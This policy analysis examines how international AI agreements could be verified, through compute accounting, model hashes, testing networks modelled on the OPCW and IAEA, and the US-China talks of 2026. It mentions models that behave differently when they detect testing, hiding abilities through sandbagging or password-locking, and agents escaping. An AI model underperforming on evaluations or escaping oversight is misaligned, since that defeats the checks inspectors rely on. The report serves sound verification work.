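But even an honest state may have good reasons to refuse verification, because the information that proves its compliance may also help an enemy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces against him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have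 to look inside civilian biotechnology companies.

AI developers have similar worries about their models, since a thief who copies a model's weights has the model. One possible solution is to run the inspectors' test inside protected hardware that keeps the weights and the test questions secret and releases only a pass or fail result.

### What would an AI agreement need to verify?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to check that a state's declared AI work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Behavioural testing, giving a model questions or tasks and observing what it does, helps mainly with checking whether declared work followed the rules.

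| Commitment | Can behavioural testing check it? | What else inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Declare all large computing sites | No | Site inspections, chip sales records and intelligence |
| Keep training runs below a set size | No, though a surprisingly capable model might raise suspicion | Hardware records and partial reruns of the declared work |
| Deploy only the model that passed evaluation | Partly, since similar answers suggest the same model | A digital fingerprint of the model, and checks for secret copies |
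| Stay below a capability threshold | It can prove a breach but not compliance | A version of the model without safeguards, and proof that it is the right model |
| Keep required safeguards running | Partly, for the version tested | Records from every running copy, interviews and whistleblowers |

Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also describes a remote method, in which a chip answers signals from servers at known locations. Signals take time to travel, so a reply within 10 milliseconds over optical fibre puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. However, someone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the reply from another machine. On-site inspections need no new technology, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*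 (2026) notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation. Those four limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. To check such a limit, inspectors can compare what a site's chips could have done with what its operator says they did.

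Suppose a treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁵ operations. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at about 40% of their top speed, can perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If inspectors confirm that 80% of these went to permitted work, about 6 × 10²⁴ remain unexplained, which is too few for a prohibited run. Two such sites would have about 1.2 × 10²⁵ unexplained operations between them, so they could hide a prohibited run by working together.

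Even if the operator is honest, the computation it declares may not match what its chips did. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory might use 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. To confirm what the chips did, inspectors could rerun part of the declared work, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted with the model. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require a state to switch off its chips if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about how it is using them.

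**The identity of a model.** Developers often change a model between an outside evaluation and its release. Inspectors could detect this with a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights and software. Changing even one number in the model changes the code, so matching codes show that the deployed model is the one inspectors evaluated. Secure hardware would have to produce the code, because otherwise a state could send the right code while running a different model. Inspectors could also repeat their test questions through the model's public service, but this would miss a secret copy that the state used for cyberattacks.

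**Safeguards.** A test may show that a filter blocks questions about biological weapons. The operator could then relax the filter, give the model a new tool or send some users to a different version. Inspectors would therefore need records of the settings on every copy of the model and a way to check them. Employees might tell inspectors if the records were false. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, but their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

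### Why is a clean test weak evidence?

Breaking into a practice network proves that a model can do so, but failing shows only that it did not succeed under those conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about the test set-up unless it includes an account of how the testers tried to bring those capabilities out.

Suppose inspectors think there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack. Their test detects this ability 60% of the time when it is present, and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability is:

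(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70) ≈ 15%

The risk has halved, but it is still high. A better test, which detected the ability 95% of the time, would reduce it to about 2%. But if the state secretly weakened the model before handing it over, the first test might have only a 10% chance of detecting the ability. The risk after a clean result would then be 28%, and the inspectors would have learned almost nothing. They would see the same clean result in all three cases and might not know which one they were in.

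Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Other problems appear only in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). UK AISI wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify that a system is safe, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports.

That review also gives an opposing argument from the researcher Luca Righetti, that a model which does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect. Doing well proves less, since a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. This is a good argument when the testers have the right model and have made a serious effort to bring out its abilities. Under a treaty, they might not be sure of either. Scher and Thiergart found that outside evaluations relied almost entirely on trusting developers not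 to work against the evaluators.

Easy tests could still be useful in an agreement as a trigger for closer inspection. If a model passed a basic hacking test, that would not break any rule, but its developer would have to let inspectors run harder tests with full access.

### Example: inspecting 5 of 20 data centres

Suppose a state declares 20 data centres. Two of them host prohibited training runs, and inspectors choose 5 of the 20 at random. There are C(20,5), or 15,504, ways to choose 5 sites, and C(18,5), or 8,568, of these miss both prohibited runs. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

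1 − C(18,5) ÷ C(20,5) = 1 − 8,568 ÷ 15,504 ≈ 45%

| Sites inspected | Chance of finding a violation if 2 sites are cheating | If only 1 site is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 25% |
| 10 | 76% | 50% |
| 15 | 95% | 75% |
| 19 | 100% | 95% |

A 45% chance of discovery might deter a company that would lose its licence, but it might not deter a government that expects the run to give it a military advantage. Repeated visits help, because large training runs often last for months. If inspectors drew a new random sample of five sites every month, their chance of catching a three-month run would rise to 83%. If the state learned the selection early, however, it could pause the run or move it.

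These figures also assume that inspectors always recognise a prohibited run when they visit the right site. If they recognised one only half the time, the chance of success with five visits would fall from 45% to 24%. Even visiting all 20 sites would give them only a 75% chance.

The calculation covers only the 20 sites that the state itself listed. If the state moved both prohibited runs to an undeclared twenty-first data centre, inspectors could visit every declared site and find nothing. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. Better inspections of declared sites could therefore lead cheats to move violations to hidden ones.

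Governments would need other evidence to find hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot data centres with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. That estimate rests on a single analysis, in which software searching satellite images missed all four smaller sites in its sample. A site with 100 H100s would fit in a shipping container with no distinctive equipment outside.

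Sales records help limit how much a state could hide. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. As the training example above shows, even the smallest of these sites could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether states could hide data centres under the sea, though it is unclear whether they could build them large enough for frontier training.

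Intelligence agencies might find a site that didn't show up in satellite images or sales records. A government might then hesitate to share the evidence, because that could reveal where the evidence came from.

### What could serve both purposes?

Brundage and colleagues place product assurance and treaty verification on one four-level scale. At the lowest level, an audit lasts a few weeks or months and costs roughly US$300,000 to US$600,000, and the auditors largely trust the company's statements. At the highest level, which they call "treaty-grade", several independent teams watch the company continuously, make surprise visits and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that this level would cost several million dollars a year and might become possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

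Singapore's pilot projects fall short of even the lowest level, because they tested applications rather than the underlying models. Some of Singapore's methods would still be useful to treaty inspectors.

**Test methods.** The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a first joint test that Singapore led with the United States and Britain. The test covered a foundation model, so it is a closer precedent for verifying a treaty than the tests of companies' chatbots. The later study with South Korea is even more useful because it compared results from two laboratories. A state that failed a test would probably dispute the scoring first, and a second laboratory's result would help settle the dispute. Singapore's multilingual tests would also be useful for verification, because a required safeguard should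 work in every language that people use with the model.

**Accreditation.** An international body could copy the AI Verify Foundation's limits on what each accreditation covers and how long it lasts. It would need to add security vetting and much stricter rules on independence. Brundage and colleagues say that someone other than the audited company must pay for the second-highest level of audit. The international body would also have to drop the requirement that testers commit to doing business in Singapore.

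**Secure logs.** IMDA already advises companies to record what their agents do, but the companies keep the records themselves. Treaty inspectors would need records that the state could not rewrite. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this for a known data centre:

1. The inspectors capture all the data that enters and leaves.
2. They store a hash of the data and the time, so that nobody can change the record later without detection.
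3. When the inspectors ask, the operator shows that its declared work matches the stored hashes.

A hospital could use a simpler version to prove that nobody had altered its agent's logs. Neither version would reveal a data centre the inspectors did not know about.

Other parts of Singapore's system would not work for verifying a treaty. A state could write excellent documents for the AI Verify checklist while cheating. Singapore also lets companies choose which risks to test, set their own thresholds and keep the results private. That makes sense for volunteers trying to improve a product, but a treaty would have to set the risks and thresholds itself and require states to disclose the results.

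Moonshot, Singapore's software for testing language models, would need only some changes to be used for verifying a treaty. Its code is public, so rival governments could check it for hidden functions before agreeing to use it. But inspectors would have to write new questions and keep them secret, because Singapore has published some of its test sets and a state could train its model to pass them.

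## Would the laboratory networks of the OPCW and IAEA work for AI?

An AI body could copy much of how these two organisations choose laboratories, check their work and compare their results. The measurements would be harder to copy, because the ability that testers find in an AI model depends partly on how much effort they put into looking for it, whereas a chemical has a fixed structure that any good laboratory can recognise.

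In both systems, national laboratories supply measurements and the international body judges what they mean. A chemist in Singapore may report that a vial contains traces of a nerve agent, but does not decide whether a state has broken the treaty.

### How does a laboratory qualify to work for the OPCW?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends most of its real samples to national laboratories that it has approved, called designated laboratories. To be approved, a laboratory first needs accreditation for analysing chemical warfare agents, usually under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. It must then pass the OPCW's proficiency tests, in which it receives samples spiked with chemicals and has to identify those chemicals.

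According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory must have taken at least three of the last five tests. Its three most recent grades must be all As, or two As and a B. It normally has to take a test every year to keep its designation.

The grading is strict. In the test that ended in March 2026, only 12 of the 25 regular participants earned an A, which required identifying all seven chemicals in the samples with enough supporting data. Missing one meant a B. A Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven but got a D because its data did not prove any of them (OPCW, 2026). Reporting a chemical that isn't there is worse still, and in a real case it could lead to a false accusation of chemical warfare. A Moroccan police laboratory that reported two such chemicals in a 2025 test on biomedical samples got an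 F (OPCW, 2025).

Laboratories that make errors must explain the cause and the remedy before they can take another test. The OPCW can also suspend or withdraw a laboratory's designation, after which the laboratory receives no real samples. By March 2026 the OPCW had designated 29 laboratories in 24 countries for environmental samples, such as soil, and had suspended four of them. Judging by the grades, the suspended laboratories appear to have been in India, Japan, Poland and Romania.

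The list includes laboratories from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, and many of them belong to defence ministries or armed forces. Laboratories from rival countries also help run the tests. For the eleventh biomedical test, the OPCW arranged for a British defence laboratory to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory to help evaluate the results (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW regularly checks whether each laboratory gets the right answers, so nobody has to believe that a Chinese or American military laboratory is neutral.

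### What is DSO's role?

Singapore's DSO National Laboratories has done very well in these tests. It was on the March 2026 list for environmental samples, with an A in each of its last three tests. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024) also lists it for biomedical samples. It earned another A in the 2025 biomedical test, which covered two nerve agents of the Novichok family and their breakdown products. No other Southeast Asian country had a laboratory on either list. Two Malaysian laboratories took the latest environmental test and got a C and a D.

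DSO's senior chemist Chua Hoe Chee has also served as a scientific adviser to the OPCW, according to Tham in *Agent for Chemical Defence*. Public records do not show how many real cases the laboratory has worked on. The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories contribute to which activities, and all of them work under strict confidentiality agreements, according to its *Designated Laboratories* page.

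DSO's part in one early exercise is public. In January 2003 it prepared an organic liquid in Singapore to stand in for an inspection sample. An OPCW team leader split the liquid into vials, sealed them and sent them to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands. Staff there checked the seals and weights of five vials, stored two, and sent one each to laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States.

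Each laboratory received two more vials that looked the same. One was a control, to which the OPCW had added a known chemical, and the other was a blank with nothing to find. If a laboratory misses the chemical in the control, it may have missed something in the real sample too. If it finds a chemical in the blank, its equipment may be dirty or its method faulty.

The OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) reports that all three laboratories got the control and the blank right and found the same treaty-controlled chemical in the sample from Singapore. One of them also found a second controlled chemical after concentrating the sample much more.

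The report recommended making the proficiency tests more like this. Slides on the website of AFAD, Türkiye's disaster agency, show that participants now receive blanks and controls with their samples.

Inspectors divide each sample into eight portions. The inspected state keeps one so it can check the result itself. The inspectors use two on site and set aside five for outside analysis. At least two laboratories must carry out that analysis, according to the OPCW.

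### A real investigation: the grenades at Mariivka

On 28 February 2025, Ukrainian border guards near the village of Mariivka shot at an approaching drone. It came down and burned about 50 metres from their dugout, and they found two gas grenades with it. The next day, investigators from Ukraine's security service collected seven samples: the grenades, the drone, soil and vegetation from beside the grenades, and soil and vegetation from about 15 metres away for comparison. They sealed the samples and filmed their work.

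Ukraine then asked the OPCW for help. An OPCW team checked the seals, put each sample inside a second sealed package and sent it to the OPCW's laboratory. The team also interviewed six people and compared their accounts with the videos and the records of how the samples changed hands.

At the laboratory, staff unpacked the samples in front of Ukrainian observers and divided them into two matching sets. The OPCW's director-general chose two designated laboratories, which analysed the samples separately. They looked mainly for chemical weapons, explosives and riot control agents such as CS, a tear gas. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) sets out their findings side by side.

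| Sample | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grenade 1 | CS | CS |
| Vegetation beside grenade 1 | CS | CS |
| Grenade 2, burned | Related chemicals only | CS at a very low level, and related chemicals |
| Soil beside grenade 2 | Explosives only | CS at a low level, and explosives |
| Soil 15 metres away | Nothing relevant | CS at a very low level |
| Vegetation 15 metres away | Nothing relevant | Nothing relevant |
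| Drone | Nothing relevant | CS at a very low level |

The laboratories disagreed about whether four of the seven samples contained CS. All four disagreements involved small amounts, which a more sensitive method may detect. Two laboratories had also disagreed about samples from an October 2024 incident in Ukraine, with one finding CS in some soil and the other finding nothing relevant (OPCW, 2025).

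The OPCW team, not the laboratories, wrote the conclusions. Its conclusions about the grenades were well supported, since both laboratories had found CS or related chemicals in each of them. It was less careful about the traces, stating that the drone and the distant soil contained CS without repeating that only one laboratory had found it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of CS as a method of warfare, but the team did not say who had sent the drone. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes that the OPCW's previous report did not name a culprit either. The member states decide what to do about a violation. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, after OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons.

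Russia rejected the findings. According to TASS, its diplomats called the items "alleged trophies" and argued that a request for technical assistance did not entitle the OPCW to investigate. Better chemistry would not answer these objections, which are about the origin of the samples and the OPCW's mandate. Russia had a point about the samples, since one side in the war had collected them. Seals and custody records can show that nobody tampered with a sample after it was packed, but they are much weaker evidence of what happened before.

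### How does the IAEA use laboratories?

The IAEA does more of its own analysis than the OPCW, whose laboratory analyses very few real samples (OPCW, 2024). The IAEA has two laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, one that analyses nuclear material and one that analyses environmental samples. More than 20 national and European laboratories support them.

IAEA inspectors take small samples of uranium or plutonium from declared stocks. The laboratories measure the quantity and the mix of isotopes, and the agency compares the results with the operator's records. This helps show whether material has gone missing.

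Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. Nuclear work leaves dust that is very hard to remove, and one invisible particle can show how far someone enriched the uranium. The IAEA codes these samples so that the national laboratories do not know where they came from. It also checks the laboratories by sending them blanks and samples of known composition.

The results still need interpreting. In 2003, swipes from Iran contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran said had come from second-hand centrifuge parts. The laboratories could describe the particles but not determine how they got there. The IAEA obtained parts from Pakistan, the source of the equipment, and by August 2005 it thought the evidence mostly supported Iran's explanation. The next month, its Board of Governors still found Iran in non-compliance, because Iran had hidden other nuclear work for years.

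No Singapore laboratory seems to belong to the IAEA's network, which is not surprising for a country without nuclear facilities. Singapore's experience of this kind of work therefore comes almost entirely from chemistry.

### What would an AI version look like?

Suppose a treaty restricts models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, and its secretariat wants to test one. It has already designated several national institutes, each of which is accredited for secure testing and takes a yearly proficiency test on models whose abilities the secretariat knows. The existing network of AI safety institutes compares methods but does not grade its members or suspend weak ones.

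The secretariat could then proceed as follows:

1. It obtains the model, keeps a sealed copy and records its hash, which would reveal any later change.
2. It prepares a control, a model that it knows can solve certain hacking tasks, and a blank, a model that it knows cannot.
3. It labels the three models A, B and C, and gives three institutes access to them, along with the same 50 unpublished tasks.
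4. The institutes work separately, with the same tools and number of attempts, and return their scores and complete logs.
5. The secretariat matches the labels to the models and compares the results.

Suppose the treaty requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 10 of the 50 tasks.

| Institute | Control (can solve 30) | Blank (can solve none) | Inspected model |
|---|---|---|---|
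| 1 | 29 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 28 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | 15 | 0 | 3 |

The inspected model's average score is 9.7, so a secretariat that averaged the results would clear the model. But Institute 3 found only half of what the control could do, so its low score for the inspected model is poor evidence that the model is below the limit. The other two institutes did well on the control, and both put the inspected model above the limit. If Institute 3 had reported successes on the blank, the secretariat would suspect that the answers had leaked or that the scoring was faulty.

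The logs matter as much as the scores. The OPCW gives a laboratory no credit for naming a chemical without proving the identification. An AI institute should likewise have to show each successful attack in enough detail for another institute to repeat it. A repeatable attack proves that the model has the ability, even if every other institute missed it at first.

Using several institutes helps only if they make different mistakes. If each has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous ability and they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 84% with two institutes and about 94% with three. But if they all use the same faulty software, the extra institutes may add nothing. They should therefore share tasks and scoring rules but build their testing systems separately, as Singapore and South Korea did in their study of AI agents.

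### Where does the analogy break down?

In some ways, a model is easier to share than a chemical. Every copy is identical and testing doesn't use it up, so a fourth institute could settle a dispute years later. But anyone who steals a copy has the whole model, whereas a stolen vial holds only a few drops, and each institute that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. The 2003 exercise found weaknesses in physical security even at the OPCW's laboratory, which would have needed guards around the clock while it held real samples.

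The secretariat could reduce the risk by keeping the model at one secure site and having the institutes send testers or connect remotely. Developers already give outside testers remote access, but remote testers must trust whoever operates the computers to run the right model. Special hardware could prove which model is running, and commercial versions exist, but no treaty between rivals has relied on such hardware.

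A government may also refuse to let a model leave the country. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required that no sample collected in the United States go abroad for analysis. The OPCW has designated American laboratories that could analyse such samples, but other governments might trust the results less. For AI, foreign testers could travel to the model and work there under supervision.

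**Patching.** A developer can change a model overnight, whereas soil collected today can still show what fell on it yesterday. A hash of the model's files would reveal a change, much as a seal reveals tampering with a sample. Hashing is well tested, and Ukraine gave the OPCW hashes for its video files from Mariivka. A treaty could require a new hash and a new test after every major change to a model.

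A major change would be hard to define, because correcting one word in a system's instructions alters the hash as much as months of extra training would. The secretariat could run a short set of tasks after each update and repeat the full test if the scores changed. Developers run similar checks on their own products, but nobody has tried this as a treaty rule. The secretariat would also need new secret tasks each time.

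A seal also cannot help if the developer hands over the wrong file, which is the same weakness as at Mariivka. Ideally, inspectors would copy the model themselves from the machines that run it for users. This is also untried, and developers would probably resist it.

**Effort.** How hard a laboratory looks can affect the results of chemical tests too, but less than it affects AI tests. In the 2003 exercise, one laboratory found an extra chemical because it concentrated the sample more than the others did. The OPCW can limit such differences by setting the lowest concentration that laboratories have to report. The amount of each chemical in a vial is fixed, whereas what a model can do depends on its tools, instructions and time, and may change next year if someone invents a better technique.

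The secretariat could split the test into two rounds. In one, every institute would get the same tools and number of attempts, so their scores could be compared. In the other, institutes could try anything within a set period and would report how much effort they made. AI institutes have already run joint tests with a fixed number of attempts. The open round would be better at finding dangerous abilities, but nobody has yet used one to compare national institutes for a treaty.

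A control model with a hidden ability would show which institutes had tried hard enough to find it. Researchers have built "password-locked" models, which perform badly on a subject unless the prompt contains a secret password. An institute that drew out the ability without the password would have shown skill. The technique works in research, but using it to grade and suspend government institutes would be new.

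**Reference standards.** CS has one molecular structure, so chemists who disagree about a sample can compare their data with the same reference. There is no comparable standard for an AI agent's ability to carry out a cyberattack. When Singapore and South Korea got very different scores for the same AI agent, they had no correct score to check theirs against.

The secretariat could keep a set of reference models and have every institute test them alongside the model under inspection. Open-weight models would suit this because they are public and a saved copy never changes. An institute that always scored them too low would have a fault in its testing system. But reference models would only make the scores consistent, not show that a hacking score predicts what the model could do to a real power station, so all the institutes could agree on a misleading score.

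A planted ability may also be easier to find than one that a model picked up in ordinary training, so an institute could get top marks on every control and still miss the second kind. The OPCW has less of this problem, because it can put the actual nerve agent in the sample. An AI secretariat could use a model that really has a dangerous ability, but it would then have to send that model to every institute it graded.

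An AI network should therefore be more centralised than the OPCW's, at least for unreleased frontier models. The secretariat would need its own secure laboratory, as the IAEA has, and national institutes would send people there instead of receiving copies of the models. The OPCW's method suits open-weight models much better, since anyone can already download them.

The existing AI safety institutes could try that version now, without a treaty. They would need an open-weight model, a harmless planted ability, a blank and three institutes willing to have their grades published. A fourth institute could prepare the control and keep the answers secret, much as DSO prepared the sample in 2003.

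## Would China and the United States accept AI test results from Singapore?

Neither government has said whether it would accept Singapore's results. Judging by their current positions, both might use them as information, but neither would let Singapore decide whether it had broken a rule. Singapore's reputation is part of the reason, but Washington also opposes giving any international body authority over AI, and Beijing wants such a body to be under the UN.

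### Is Singapore aligned with the United States?

In defence, it largely is. In other areas its ties are much more mixed.

| Area | Ties with the United States | Ties with China |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | American forces use Singapore's bases under a 1990 agreement, extended in 2019 for 15 years; 20 F-35 fighters ordered | Defence exchange agreement from 2008, widened in 2019; joint exercises |
| Trade and investment | Largest foreign investor in Singapore; free trade agreement since 2004 | Became Singapore's largest trading partner in 2013; major destination for Singaporean investment |
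| AI companies | Microsoft and Anthropic have agreements with the government; GIC owns part of Anthropic | Alibaba Cloud has its international headquarters in Singapore, and TikTok one of its two |
| National language model | Versions of SEA-LION built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama | A version built on Alibaba's Qwen, released in November 2025 |

Unlike Japan and the Philippines, Singapore has no mutual-defence treaty with the United States, so neither country is obliged to fight for the other. Singapore reportedly turned down "major non-NATO ally" status in 2003.

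Singapore's government says it does not choose between China and the United States. The Star's *Singapore will be useful to all global partners* (2025) reports that Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan described its approach as consistency and honesty with both. He has also acknowledged the limits of this approach, saying in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Transcript of Keynote Dialogue at the Singapore Institute of International Affairs* (2025) that Singapore will usually be "the smallest stakeholder in the room" and so will come under more pressure.

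Both China and the United States have put some pressure on Singapore. In November 2016, Hong Kong customs seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan, and held them for two months while Beijing complained about Singapore's military ties with the island. In 2026, China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Chinese threat to Singapore* argues that this decision turned the AI race from a commercial rivalry into a security one, with dire consequences for Singapore's efforts to balance its relations with the two powers.

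American officials have their own doubts. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule for AI chips and the weights of advanced closed models. It gave the easiest access to 18 close partners, and Singapore was not one of them. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but the Aperia and Megaspeed investigations have kept up the suspicion that restricted chips reach China through Singapore.

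"US-aligned" is therefore a fair description of Singapore's defence policy, but not of the country as a whole. That distinction may do little to make its test results acceptable to both powers. Even if Chinese officials trusted Singapore not to fake a result, they could suspect that a country which relies on American fighters and chips might come under pressure to share what its testers learned. American officials could have the same worry because Singapore hosts many Chinese technology companies.

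### What would China want from outside testing?

China's official documents support AI testing but do not say that foreigners should do it. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk. It also calls on states to respect one another's sovereignty and supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Singapore's idea of a UN convention fits the Chinese position better than a Singaporean testing service would.

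Some influential Chinese experts want to work with the United States on the worst AI risks, although their calls for cooperation were not official policy. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February 2026, and that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had urged the two governments a month earlier to revive their official talks.

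China also has its own testers. Since August 2023, companies whose public chatbots could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tests models, as do several universities and state-backed laboratories. The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in 2025, brings some of these bodies together to work with foreign AI safety institutes.

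Much of China's compulsory testing concerns political content, which must reflect "core socialist values". Beijing is very unlikely to invite a foreign institute to assess that. An agreement would have a better chance if it covered only dangers that both governments recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

China has accepted a good deal of inspection under chemical weapons and nuclear treaties. It has received hundreds of OPCW inspections, and its laboratories belong to the OPCW's network. In 2002 it became the first of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force, although it chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection.

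China has been more wary of letting inspections lead to political consequences. In 2018 it voted against giving the OPCW the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. When states negotiated the nuclear test ban in the 1990s, China wanted on-site inspections to be hard to start, and the treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve each one.

This record suggests, but cannot prove, that China would accept technical checks if it had helped write the rules, Chinese experts took part, and governments kept control of the verdict. A test by Singapore alone would meet at most the last of these conditions.

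### What would the United States want?

President Trump has usually opposed strong rules on AI. On the day Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, Trump posted that he wanted AI left "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, welcomed dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

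The Trump administration does accept some outside checks on AI companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The promise follows from a voluntary accord that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. An auditor would work under contract to the company, as Singapore's accredited testers do. This kind of assurance gives a foreign government no right to see the findings.

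A Singaporean firm could in principle compete for some of that work. But if an American company hired one, the US government would be tolerating a business decision rather than accepting Singapore's authority.

Security is a bigger obstacle than ideology. Developers fear the theft of their models' weights, and even a model's answers have some value, because others can train their own models on them, which is called distillation. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless.

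Testers who connect remotely do not receive the model's weights, and a test of a few thousand prompts would reveal far less than a distillation campaign. But a dangerous-capability assessment would use a version of the model that does not refuse requests, which is the version a developer least wants to share. The US government briefly discouraged companies from sharing new models even with the UK AISI, so Singapore could expect more difficulty than the UK in getting access.

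American caution about inspectors also predates AI. The 1998 law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The US agreement with the IAEA excludes sites of direct national security significance. China and the United States differ over the UN, but they behave fairly similarly when inspectors might see military secrets.

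### What did the two governments agree in 2026?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and China's foreign ministry then announced that the two countries would start a government-to-government dialogue on it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had made no formal announcement, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed the dialogue.

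Expectations for the first round of AI talks between the United States and China were low. The consultant Paul Triolo predicted that the two sides would try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Agreeing on terms would be useful groundwork for testing, since a rule about frontier models needs a definition of them.

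**September, New York and Washington.** Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the countries would only have to admit that they share vulnerabilities, and would not need strategic trust. Sun suggested named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents.

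Such channels have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the main question was whether the two sides would use the new system. He also said that it lacked a role for companies. Companies will usually be the first to know that an agent has escaped.

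At the summit later that week, Trump and Xi established a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed on a channel for incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed the channel and said they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. Stan points out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. The next exchange was due by November, but there seems to be no public account of it.

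Trump and Xi met for about an hour at a regional summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control or suppress AI.

Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work.

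The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), does not mention a military agreement. It says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The White House said in September that both leaders would say "super intelligence", but in this account only Trump uses the term, while Xi still refers to artificial intelligence.

China and the United States also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected the leaders to meet again in Miami in December.

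None of the published terms from these meetings mentions third-party testing. The Chinese account of Shenzhen does not mention testing at all, and the September agreement reportedly covers only dialogue and incidents. An outside laboratory would also find it nearly impossible to check a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, because that promise concerns how officers use a system rather than what the system can do.

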